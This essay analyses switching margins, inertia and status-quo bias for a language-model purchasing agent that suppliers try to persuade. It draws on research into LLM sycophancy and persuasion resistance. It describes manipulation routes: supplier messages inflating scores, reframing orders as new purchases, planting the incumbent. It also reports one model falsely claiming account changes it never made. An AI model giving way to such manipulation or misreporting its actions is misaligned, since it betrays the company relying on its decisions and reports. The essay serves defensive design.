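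In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the information in each question stayed the same, so the rebuttals could add only reasoning. These rebuttals led the models to correct 56% of their wrong answers when presented side by side and 66% when presented in conversation. A test that admitted only new facts would have blocked all these corrections.

It would also have blocked the damage to right answers, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the first decision is right. If the first decision is right 90% of the time and the models behave as they did in the experiment, weighing the arguments side by side lowers accuracy from 90% to about 68%, and weighing them in conversation lowers it to about 56%. Weighing them side by side improves accuracy only if the first decision is right less than about 64% of the time, and in conversation the limit is about 59%.

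When the suppliers scored 71 and 70, the chance that A was actually better was 59%. In such a near-tie, considering a new argument could help slightly, as long as the agent compares both sides together. But Kim and Khashabi took their rebuttals from models that had answered the question honestly. A supplier that chooses its arguments to persuade would probably overturn more correct decisions, which would lower the break-even point.

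The agent can admit some reinterpretations and reject others. It can check the claim about the boxes by comparing two numbers, regardless of who sends the claim or how it is worded, but it can't check in the same way whether flexibility deserves more weight. The second step of the test could therefore also accept an error as grounds for reopening the decision if the agent can demonstrate the error from its own record. The agent should then check B's boxes against the same 14 kg, since B has no reason to say so if its boxes are also too weak.

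Some valuable reinterpretations can't be reduced to a comparison of numbers. The justices in *Kimble* could turn away an argument they thought correct partly because Kimble could take it to Congress. An agent with a strict test similarly needs someone else, such as a purchasing manager, to see the arguments it has refused to weigh.

Such an outlet may not work well in practice. The New York Times reported that Justice Alito, in his dissent, held out little hope that Congress would act, because "passing legislation is no easy task". Similarly, a manager who receives fifty rejected sales messages a day may not read them. B could also persuade the manager, but the manager is a person who can be held responsible for the order.

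### When no argument may reopen a decision

The strictest option is a rule that no argument can override. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted some rules of this kind. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the models should behave. The company mostly prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgment, but its post *Claude's new constitution* also describes "hard constraints", which prohibit a few high-stakes behaviours absolutely.

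No new consideration should reopen a decision about something Claude must never do. The answer should stay the same even if a user presents new facts, an argument that looks flawless, or both. Claude can refuse to act on an argument without first finding the mistake in it.

Anthropic uses fixed rules partly because they make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes another reason from the constitution, the worry that the company's efforts to give Claude good values will fail. If the model's values are faulty, its judgment of an argument for crossing a limit may be faulty too.

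Such a rule makes sense when crossing a limit wrongly does much more harm than refusing wrongly. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, crossing is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the argument is right. The models in these experiments abandoned many correct answers after a single reply, so they could hardly justify that much confidence. If both mistakes do equal harm, as they roughly might in choosing between A and B, the agent needs to be only 50% sure, and refusing every argument would discard useful information.

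Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules can also work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A purchasing agent could limit that risk by applying fixed rules only to the procedure and leaving the choice of supplier open. For example, the company might decide that no message from a supplier may ever change the scoring weights. If the company then started shipping glass jars, and supplier B was the first to notice that the weight on box strength was now too low, the agent would still have to refuse to change it, and only the purchasing manager could.

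## Keeping the status quo when options cannot be ranked

A purchasing manager can correct the weight on box strength only if someone at the company knows how much box strength matters to it, and sometimes nobody does. Suppose supplier A's packaging is cheaper, supplier B's causes less pollution, and the company has never decided how much extra it would pay for cleaner boxes. Even if the agent measured both prices and pollution levels perfectly, it still could not tell which offer is better.

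In the near-ties discussed so far, the agent was unsure because its scores contained errors. Better evidence about the suppliers would shrink those errors, but it can't determine how the company should trade money against pollution.

A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish equal options from options that can't be ranked. If A and B were exactly equal in value, a 1% discount from A would make A the better choice. If the company can't rank them, it may still be unable to say whether A is better than B after the discount, even though A is better with the discount than without it.

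Economists call preferences *complete* if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Hill (2018) notes that critics have challenged this requirement as unrealistic and as more than rationality demands. Incomplete preferences also arise in groups. A company whose finance and environmental departments disagree may have no single ranking of its options, even if each department has one.

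The agent still has to buy boxes from somebody. If it can't rank the suppliers, it could pick one at random, choose whichever wrote last, or keep its current one.

### Bewley's inertia rule

The economist Truman Bewley worked out the case for keeping the current option in a 1986 discussion paper, later published as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. "Knightian" refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment in the set. Under the *inertia* rule, the decision maker leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers in this sense.

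Suppose lawmakers may ban plastic-lined boxes, which A sells and B doesn't. If the ban passes, A is worth 30 points and B is worth 60. If it fails, A is worth 80 and B is worth 65. One good forecaster puts the chance of a ban at 20% and another puts it at 60%, and the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other.

Under the 20% forecast, A is worth 70 on average (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80) and B 64, so A leads by 6. Under the 60% forecast, A is worth 50 and B 62, so B leads by 12. Neither supplier is better under both forecasts, so the agent keeps whichever it already has. B would need to offer a discount worth more than 6 points to replace A, and A would need to offer one worth more than 12 to replace B, so the region of inaction is 18 points wide.

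A fixed margin can produce the same region. If the agent settled on a 40% chance of a ban, B would lead by 3 points. With a switching margin of 9 points, B would again need more than 6 extra points to replace A, and A would need more than 12 to replace B.

The two rules give different answers for other challengers. Supplier C sells the same boxes as A for slightly less, a saving worth 1 point. Supplier D specialises in plastic-free boxes, which are worth 95 points if the ban passes and 55 if it fails. A is the incumbent in every row of the table.

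| Challenger | Lead over A at 20% | Lead at 60% | Lead at 40% | Bewley's rule | Margin of 9 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −6 | 12 | 3 | Keep A | Keep A |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | Switch | Keep A |
| D | −7 | 29 | 11 | Keep A | Switch |

Bewley's rule in effect sets a separate margin for each pair of suppliers, equal to half the difference between the highest and lowest estimates of the challenger's lead. The margin is 9 for B and 18 for D. It is zero for C because the ban affects A and C equally.

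That zero is sensible if C's lower price is real, but it leaves the agent open to manipulation, because C gets the order if a message makes it look just 1 point better under both forecasts. The self-adjusting Ladder had much the same weakness. A company worried about inflated scores would therefore have to add a separate margin to Bewley's rule.

Suppliers could also try to change the set of probabilities. If B convinces the agent that the chance of a ban is at least 35%, B leads under every remaining forecast and wins without a discount. A can protect itself by persuading the agent to take a 5% chance seriously as well, so that B's discount must be worth more than 12.75 points instead of 6. The company could prevent both tactics by deciding itself which forecasts the agent considers, as it might with the scoring weights.

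Bewley's formal theory deals with unknown probabilities and assumes that the decision maker can rank outcomes that are certain. The same arithmetic works for unsettled values. Suppose supplier A scores 80 for price and 30 for cleanliness, supplier B scores 65 and 60, and the company thinks cleanliness should count for between 20% and 60% of the total. As before, A leads by 6 points at one end of the range and B leads by 12 at the other. The agent keeps its current supplier unless another is better at every weight in the range.

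Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Without a status quo, his decision maker may choose any option that no other option beats under every assignment.

Caution alone does not favour the incumbent either. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a well-known alternative that ranks options by their lowest expected value. The lowest value is 50 for A and 62 for B, so a cautious agent using this rule would choose B even if it already had A.

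Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, started instead from patterns in people's choices and built a theory that allows for status-quo bias and includes the standard theory as a special case. In their later version, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), the status quo first limits which options the decision maker considers, and the decision maker then picks the most valuable of those. Under a stronger assumption about the bias, the limit is a list of criteria, much like Bewley's list of probabilities. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) is closer to a fixed margin, because its decision maker subtracts a switching cost from the value of every alternative.

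If B, C and D all made offers at once, an agent that used the two forecasts as its criteria would consider only C and switch to it for a small, certain improvement. An agent that used the 40% estimate and a switching cost of 9 would choose D, which is a gamble on the ban.

### Trades that lead in a circle

Inertia also protects an agent from a sequence of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the company has a contract with A, and B offers to take over. An agent that swaps freely between unranked options may accept. A then offers its old boxes again, on terms 1 point worse. Compared with B, this offer is 5 points better at 20% and 13 points worse at 60%, so the agent can't rank them and may swap again. If it does, the company has the boxes it started with, on worse terms. If A and B keep worsening their offers in turn, the losses have no limit.

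Philosophers and economists call such a sequence a *money pump*, and often use it to argue that preferences must be complete. Bewley replies that inertia stops it, because the agent refuses the first swap, from A to B. A fixed margin also stops it if the scores change only when the offers do, because each swap must raise the score, and the score cannot keep rising through a series of swaps that ends where it began.

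John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, described an agent that won't trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. Nobody can lead this agent through a cycle of trades, although no single scale of value describes its choices. Wentworth compared it to a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees.

Wentworth later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argue that the committee gives up gains it could have had. In their example, two people share a pizza and each can veto a trade. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1. David values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John would veto trading mushroom for anchovy and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni.

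They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto. Suppose they would otherwise end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40% (these percentages are invented). Under the agreement, they choose at random when each veto lapses, with the chances set so that anchovy stays at 30%, mushroom falls to 20% and pepperoni rises to 50%. John's average value rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1.

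Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to commit itself to a fuller ranking whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If the agent keeps making such commitments, it ends up maximising value on a single scale, and the gaps in its preferences that justified keeping the status quo disappear.

The same problem can arise with suppliers. Suppose the company buys A's boxes on the worse terms and could switch to B, then back to A on the original terms. An agent that applies Bewley's rule to one offer at a time refuses the switch to B and stays on the worse terms. Refusing such switches prevents a sequence of them from leaving the company with worse terms, but it also blocks sequences that would lead to better terms.

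Bewley himself gave an example of a related problem, in which a person borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that somebody will offer insurance. When the offer comes, inertia leads the person to refuse it. Borrowing slightly more and planning to buy some insurance if it was offered would have been better under every probability in the set.

How much the company loses depends on assumptions, some of which Wentworth and Lorell spell out. Their committee members look ahead when they make the agreement, but not when they judge each trade. The members also share the same beliefs about which trades will come and can bind themselves to the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as informal and leave a more rigorous version to others. An agent that buys packaging once a year, with little idea of who will make the next offer, would gain much less from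 such a commitment than one that trades every minute.

Petersen (2023) disputes the conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains if it compares whole plans instead of single trades. The agent may follow any plan that no other available plan beats, but it never moves to an option worse than one it could have had earlier.

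If A is the incumbent, this agent can keep A or move to B. Once it has B, it refuses A's worsened offer, because it could have kept A's original terms. If it starts with A on the worse terms and knows that the better terms are available after a period with B, it moves to B and then either stays there or accepts A's better offer.

Petersen's theorems cover chains of decisions of any finite length, including those with uncertain events. They assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycles and don't change, and that the agent can plan ahead. He also considers agents that face unforeseen choices. If these choices bring no new options, no gaps close. If they do, some gaps may close, but under further assumptions at least one option from each group of mutually comparable options stays unranked against the others.

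In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent behaves as though its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen answered that picking one of several acceptable plans doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again.

A more important limitation for a purchasing agent is that Petersen's rule makes it easy to steer. The rule lets an agent that has A switch to B, because neither beats the other. If a little praise for B is enough to tip that choice, the agent orders B, and by its own standards it has lost nothing. The rule still protects the agent from money pumps. An agent with inertia is harder to steer but may miss gains that take two steps.

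The company could recover some of those gains by letting its agent evaluate packages of binding offers. If A and B both sign before the agent gives up its current contract, the agent can compare the final result with what it has now. It should ignore a nonbinding promise that leaving A will lead to a better deal later, since B could make that promise even if it were false.

None of these arguments covers a message that changes the agent's preferences. If B persuades the agent that pollution matters more than anything else, the agent can now rank the options, so inertia no longer applies.

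### Status-quo bias and the reversal test

People often keep what they have when they seem to have no good reason to. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports a series of experiments in which people stuck with the status quo disproportionately often. University teachers showed the same tendency when choosing health plans and retirement programmes. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Masatlioglu and Ok describe, almost half of the participants chose a particular item when they could pick freely between two. When the experimenters gave people that item first and let them exchange it, about 90% kept it.

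*Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias* (Bar-Hillel, 2004) summarises a common explanation, that people dislike giving something up more than they like gaining something equally good. Incomplete preferences could also explain Knetsch's result. People who couldn't rank the two items would choose more or less arbitrarily when free to pick, and would keep whichever they already had. The percentages alone don't show how much each explanation contributed.

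In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for people who oppose changing a quantity in one direction. If they would also oppose changing it in the other direction, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it is the status quo. Bostrom and Ord used the test on objections to raising human intelligence, since few of the objectors would want to lower it.

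Suppose B supplies 30% of the company's boxes, and the agent rejects both an increase to 40% and a cut to 20%. It might have a good reason. For instance, B's factory might be able to make only 30% of the boxes the company needs, and a smaller order might lose a bulk discount. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of changing can also justify keeping the status quo. But if the agent's only reason is that 30% is the current share, the company should doubt its judgment.

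When the choice is between A and B, the company can run a similar test by making the other supplier the incumbent. An agent that follows Bewley's rule would keep whichever supplier it already had. It can justify this apparent bias by pointing to one forecast that favours A and another that favours B. It couldn't defend keeping A over C in this way, because C is better under both forecasts. A margin against manipulation might still justify keeping A if somebody could have inflated C's score, but not if C has signed a binding offer for identical boxes at a lower price.

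A language model can invent reasons, such as claiming that price matters most when A is the incumbent and that pollution matters most when B is. The company should therefore compare the agent's reasons in the two versions. If the suppliers really cannot be ranked, the agent should describe the same conflict both times, with the same forecasts or range of weights.

### Who chose the status quo

A good reason for keeping the status quo doesn't show that the right party set it. Suppose B wrote the company's ordering software and entered itself as the current supplier. On the figures above, A would need a discount worth more than 12 points to get the order. If A had been the current supplier, B would have needed one worth more than 6. The entry is therefore worth 18 points to B. With a fixed margin of 5, it would be worth 10, twice the margin.

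Masatlioglu and Ok's theory takes the starting point as given, whoever set it. Their examples include American retirement savings plans, where people tend to stay with the default. Some models in the basket game likewise accepted a default almost every time.

In Bewley's main version, which is stricter, the starting point is what the decision maker planned to do before the new option appeared. A supplier's name that came with the software isn't part of any plan the company made, so on this reading the rule doesn't protect it.

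An agent could apply the distinction by recording, for each decision, who chose the incumbent and which alternatives they compared. If the record shows that nobody compared any, the agent should treat the order as a first choice and compare all the suppliers without a margin. The record is less help when B has manipulated the first comparison. If A and B still can't be ranked, the purchasing manager can choose between them, or the agent can draw lots, which gives B an even chance of the order however well it writes.

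## Putting a threshold into a language-model agent

Language models already tend to keep some of their decisions, even though nobody has set a margin for them. If this tendency were strong and consistent enough, a company might not need to add its own threshold.

### The stickiness models already have

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured the tendency in a two-turn experiment. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another language model, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000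 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, which had very different effects:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
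| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the display added no information about the city. The model wasn't simply copying the displayed answer. In another test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed the false answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was really its own.

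Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement. If a reasoner is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 73%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and an adviser with that accuracy disagreed, it usually changed its answer unless it had been at least 92% sure. Advice from a source that is right only half the time carries no information, yet Gemma usually followed it when its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

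A purchasing agent couldn't rely on this kind of stickiness. In a long negotiation, software often shortens the earlier conversation to save space. If that removes the agent's choice of supplier A, the agent may lose much of its resistance to switching. The effect also vanished when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the displayed answer came from a different model, so an agent that takes over an order from another agent might not resist switching away from A.

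Even when Gemma could see its own answer, it changed that answer 39% of the time when given opposing advice, which contained only a letter and an accuracy figure. Some of these changes were sensible, since the stated accuracy went as high as 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview, also old models now, were likewise more likely to keep an answer they could see. But in Suttle and Lillis's legal experiments, seeing their first decision made the Claude models more likely to abandon it, so a company can't assume that showing a model its earlier decision will make it keep that decision.

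The amount of opposition needed to change a model's answer varies too. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) reminded models how they had answered a yes-or-no question, for example about green energy, and told them what share of their peers had answered the opposite. The models rarely changed their answers when few peers disagreed, but did so much more often once disagreement passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority did. The level also depended on whether the change was from yes to no or from no to yes. A company that switched between these models would change its agent's effective margin without changing any setting.

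People seem to stop switching more readily than models do. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players each submitted a number every round to try to reach a target as a group. In medium and large groups, people mostly stopped changing their numbers as the group approached the target, but the models kept switching throughout the game.

Models also switch while they reason about a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid with walls and a locked door. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it pick a direction immediately. Its preferred direction changed six times per decision on average and settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preference had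 nearly always settled before the model stated its choice in words.

Any finite series of preferences has a last change, whether or not the model resisted switching, so this settling isn't evidence of a threshold. But the result suggests that an agent may favour B long before it says so in writing.

### A rule in code

The most direct way to build a deliberate threshold is to keep the decision and the comparison in ordinary software outside the model:

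```
when the agent first decides:
    score all offers in one call
    incumbent = offer with the highest score
    save incumbent, offers, facts and weights

when a message arrives:
    new_facts = reopening_test(message, saved record)
    if there are no new_facts:
        keep incumbent and stop
    score all offers again in one call,
        using the saved facts and new_facts
    challenger = best-scoring offer other than incumbent
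    if score(challenger) - score(incumbent) > h:
        incumbent = challenger
    save incumbent and new_facts
```

`reopening_test` is the check on new considerations described earlier. Because the program saves checked facts but not scores, eight true reports from B's customers can add up until B passes the margin, but any effect of B's wording on the scores does not carry over to the next comparison.

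A margin of 5 stays at 5 whatever B writes, because B's messages can't edit the program. But this helps only if the program controls the purchase. If the model can place orders directly, B can persuade it to order from B without the comparison ever running. The ordering system should therefore accept orders only for the supplier that the program has saved as the incumbent.

The model also shouldn't be able to edit the saved record or decide by itself that a purchase is new. Otherwise, B could argue that boxes for the spring catalogue are a separate order. A separate order has no incumbent, so no margin would protect A.

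With those gaps closed, the main weakness is the scores. The simplest method is to ask the model to rate each offer out of 100, but B's wording can raise B's rating. If the prompt mentions that A is the current supplier, the model may also favour A by an unknown amount, as Gemma did with its own answers, or turn against A, as the Claude models did with theirs. Any of these effects would move the real margin away from 5.

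The program could instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B", but these can shift without any new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row, and its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. An agent that compared A's score from its first answer with B's score from its fourth could mistake this drift for a change in the offers. Scoring all the offers in one call, as in the code above, avoids this. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by first collecting several independent answers and adding them to the prompt.

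An agent can also run the model several times and count votes. *MARS* (2026) describes a program that uses such votes to decide when parallel reasoning runs can stop early. It estimates how likely each run is to change its answer, and assumes that every run that changes will switch to the challenger. Suppose ten runs favour A, four favour B and two favour other suppliers, so A leads B by six. A run that moves from A to B cuts the lead by two, and one that moves from another supplier to B cuts it by one. Two moves of each kind would bring the lead to zero.

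The program in *MARS* saves computing time and wasn't designed to resist manipulation. Its worst case is a mathematical assumption about how the runs might turn out. If all sixteen runs read the same message from B, the message could change many of their votes at once, so sixteen votes might give little more protection than one.

B's wording has the least influence when a formula produces the scores from checked facts such as price, delivery time and measured box strength. The model then only has to extract the facts. It can still misread them, but a person can check an extracted price much more easily than a rating of 72 out of 100. Some qualities of a supplier also have no obvious measurement.

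### An agent with inertia

Code can also slow an agent's changes without a margin. Subaharan (2026) tried this with emotional tone in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*. A program outside a small language model stored a number for how positive the tone was, updated it after each exchange and put it into the next prompt. In two versions, the number had momentum, so part of each change carried over into the next turn.

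Every conversation followed the same 25-turn script, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A run counted as recovered if the stored tone became positive again after its lowest point. Subaharan also measured hysteresis as the area between the tone's path down and path back up.

| Version | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No stored tone | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored tone, no momentum | 5 of 5 | 4.4 |
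| Moderate momentum (0.8) | 5 of 5 | 6.9 |
| High momentum (0.95) | 0 of 5 | 21.2 |

With high momentum, the tone was still negative when the conversation ended, long after the hostility had stopped. The zero in the first row, by contrast, reflects an agent with no stored tone, which stayed close to neutral throughout and so had little to recover from. The five runs of each version were almost identical, so they provide little more evidence than one conversation per version would.

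Unlike a switching margin, which stops any push smaller than the margin from having an effect, momentum under Subaharan's rule lets even a small push start a movement that can continue after the push ends. With moderate momentum, a steady signal of 1 raises a stored value from 0 to 0.20, then 0.52, then 0.87. If the signal then drops to zero, the value still rises to 0.98 on the next turn. In the experiment, the tone fell further during the hostile phase when momentum was higher. A purchasing agent built this way could keep moving towards B after B had stopped writing.

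### An instruction in the prompt

A company that can't change the software around its agent can still tell the model to hold firm. This instruction might make the model give way less often to everyone, or help it tell good challenges from bad ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

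Let H be the share of wrong answers that a model gives up when a user correctly challenges them, and F the share of right answers that it gives up when a user wrongly challenges them. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (it is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier). Suppose a model accepts 84% of good challenges and 50% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of about 1. If it becomes more reluctant by one standard deviation, it accepts 50% of the good and 16% of the bad, and d′ is still about 1. A switching margin has the same effect in this model, since it raises c and leaves d′ unchanged.

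Basta and colleagues tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-6. They instructed each model to recheck its answer when a user made an unsupported claim, and to change the answer only if the recheck, or evidence the model could verify, supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily the models gave in to the user, and it improved discrimination in only one model.

That result is disappointing for a reopening test written as a prompt. It matters less to a company that only wants a margin, because a margin is meant to change reluctance. However, the company can't set the size of the change or know how large it will be in the next model.

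The same experiments show which challenges an instruction would have to withstand. When users cited sources that the models couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave in more readily and four became worse at telling good challenges from bad. Stronger wording made little difference, and only the GPT-6 models were good at telling the two kinds of challenge apart.

In a second study, the models acted as customer-support agents. Their instructions allowed them to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first study. The small Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority, and the larger Ministral 8B reported changes it hadn't made.

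The rule probably held better because the models could look up a plain condition instead of judging whether the evidence was good enough. A company could have its software apply the reopening test and the margin, then post a system message on whether the order may change. It should also check the order in the ordering system rather than rely on the agent's description of it.

Some models don't follow a procedure consistently even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In Liu (2026), *Track, Rank, Crack*, the prompt told agents researching a question to write down their confirmed facts, current hypotheses and open questions on every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so without further help, but GLM-5 followed the format on only about 15% of turns. GLM-5's compliance rose to about 99% after Liu made the format clearer and added a program that rejected incomplete responses. The experiment doesn't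 separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that an important step needs a check in code.

### Training on good and bad challenges

Developers can also train a model to reject bad challenges and accept good ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced *persuasion-balanced training* for this purpose in 2024. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* builds on their idea with a testing framework called DuET-PD and a training method called Holistic DPO.

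DuET-PD uses 1,300 multiple-choice questions about professional and academic subjects and 946 about safety. After the model answers a question, a simulated user spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The arguments appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotion, or just repeat the suggested answer. After each turn, the model answers the original question again, but this check is left out of the conversation.

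GPT-4o answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.3% after three misleading turns. The paper's text describes the 27.3% as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer, which is how the figure appeared at the beginning. The detailed results show that it is a share of *all* the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong from the start, so GPT-4o kept about 49% of its correct answers.

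It also accepted 85% of the corrections to its wrong answers, which gives a d′ of about 1. If greater reluctance to switch cut its loss of correct answers from 51% to 10%, it would accept only about 40% of those corrections, according to the signal-detection formula.

The smaller open models' answers were much easier to change than those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On average over both sets of questions, repeating the wrong answer without any argument changed 76% of the seven open models' correct answers, and no type of argument changed more. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repetition changed 32% and evidence-based arguments changed 41%.

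The researchers trained one of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better response in each pair it sees. GPT-4o-mini wrote the better responses, which refuted misleading arguments and accepted correct ones. "Resist-only" training used only the refutations, while Holistic DPO used both types of response. Both also rewarded correct first answers. The researchers also tested a prompt that told the model without DPO training to be cautious and critical, but to accept correct information.

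The table shows the results after three turns. The values of d′ come from putting the other figures into the formula above.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers lost | d′ | Safety: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers lost | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.4 | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.0 |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 0.6 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0.3 |
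| Resist-only training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.6 | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.6 |

On the knowledge questions, resist-only training had the same effect as a very wide margin. The model kept most of its right answers but also rejected most corrections, and its discrimination stayed the same. Holistic DPO made the model somewhat less likely to change its answers, but improved its discrimination no more than the cautious prompt did. With holistic DPO, accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 1.3% to 9.9% of all questions, which is still very low.

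The safety results are much better. Accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, while the model accepted about as many corrections as before. But the model may have learned to prefer safe answers whatever the user said, rather than to judge arguments, since the right answer to a safety question is the safe one. Its accuracy before any persuasion also rose, from 72% to 89%, which fits this explanation. A purchasing agent choosing between suppliers A and B has no similar shortcut to the right answer, so the knowledge results are probably the better guide for it.

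The researchers also used the same kinds of appeal in training and testing, so the results don't show how the trained model would cope with an attacker who looked for a new approach.

Setting a threshold through training has practical limits. The company needs permission and equipment to train the model, and has to repeat the work when it changes models. It also can't easily train in a margin of 5 points on small orders and 10 on large ones. Updates can also make a model easier to mislead. On the safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 94% of its right answers to misleading arguments, compared with 81% for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Newer versions of Mistral and Qwen were also easier to mislead than older ones.

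Code is therefore the best place for the margin, because only code lets the company choose a number and know that the agent is using it. Training is more useful for improving the scores that the code compares. A prompt can tell the model what the code has decided, but it is a weak substitute for the code.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested the whole defence, so this recommendation rests on separate pieces of evidence. A search of preprints released since June 2025 found no experiment in which researchers gave a tool-using agent a switching margin and then tried to manipulate the agent, though the search could have missed work published elsewhere. The closest work is Eslami and Yu's analysis of how often an agent can switch between controllers without making a machine unstable, but their analysis doesn't involve an attacker.

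Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give the same purchasing agent margins of 0, 5 and 10 points, and send each version equal numbers of misleading messages and true corrections about closely matched suppliers. If the theory is right, the agent should accept fewer of both as the margin grows, and d′ should change little. The researchers could then let the attacker read the agent's replies, and compare a margin set in code with one set by an instruction in the prompt.

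They should also record how each successful attack worked. If most attacks raised B's score past the margin, a wider margin or better scoring would help. If the agent placed orders without running the comparison, or treated them as new purchases, no margin would have stopped the attack.

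## How thresholds preserve early mistakes

An experiment that included true corrections as well as misleading messages would also measure the main drawback of a switching margin, delay. The formula for the chance of a flip already gives a rough idea of that delay. Suppose nobody is trying to mislead the agent, and supplier A holds the order but B is really better by 1 unit, where a unit is again the typical error in the difference between the scores.

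| Margin h | Chance that one comparison corrects the mistake | Average number of comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 6 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 44 |

An agent that compares suppliers once a week would need about six weeks on average to switch away from the worse one with a margin of 2, and about ten months with a margin of 3. Widening the margin from 2 to 3 cut an attacker's chance of success over 20 attempts from 30% to 2%, but it makes a legitimate correction take seven times as long.

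These averages assume that each comparison has a new random error. With a margin of 2, the agent switches only because an error eventually makes B's lead look large enough. If the scores never varied, B's measured lead would stay at 1 and the agent would never switch from A.

Real errors probably combine a lasting misjudgment with noise that changes at each comparison. If each contributes half the variance, the chance that the agent still has the wrong supplier after 20 comparisons rises from 3% to 35%, again with a margin of 2. The average wait is then infinite, because a few agents misjudge B so badly that they practically never switch.

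The first choice can make an error last. Once A has the order, the company sees A's boxes every week, so it will soon notice crushed boxes if the agent overrated A. But if the agent underrated B, the company won't see that in the warehouse, because B hasn't delivered anything.

### Near-ties that only look close

One possible defence of the margin is that it mostly matters in near-ties, where the wrong supplier is almost as good as the right one. Whether that is true depends on why the scores are close.

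Suppose A scores 71 and B scores 70 after both have supplied the company for years, and the typical error in the difference is only half a point. The two are then almost certainly about equally good. The chance that B is better is about 2%, and the company can lose hardly anything by keeping A.

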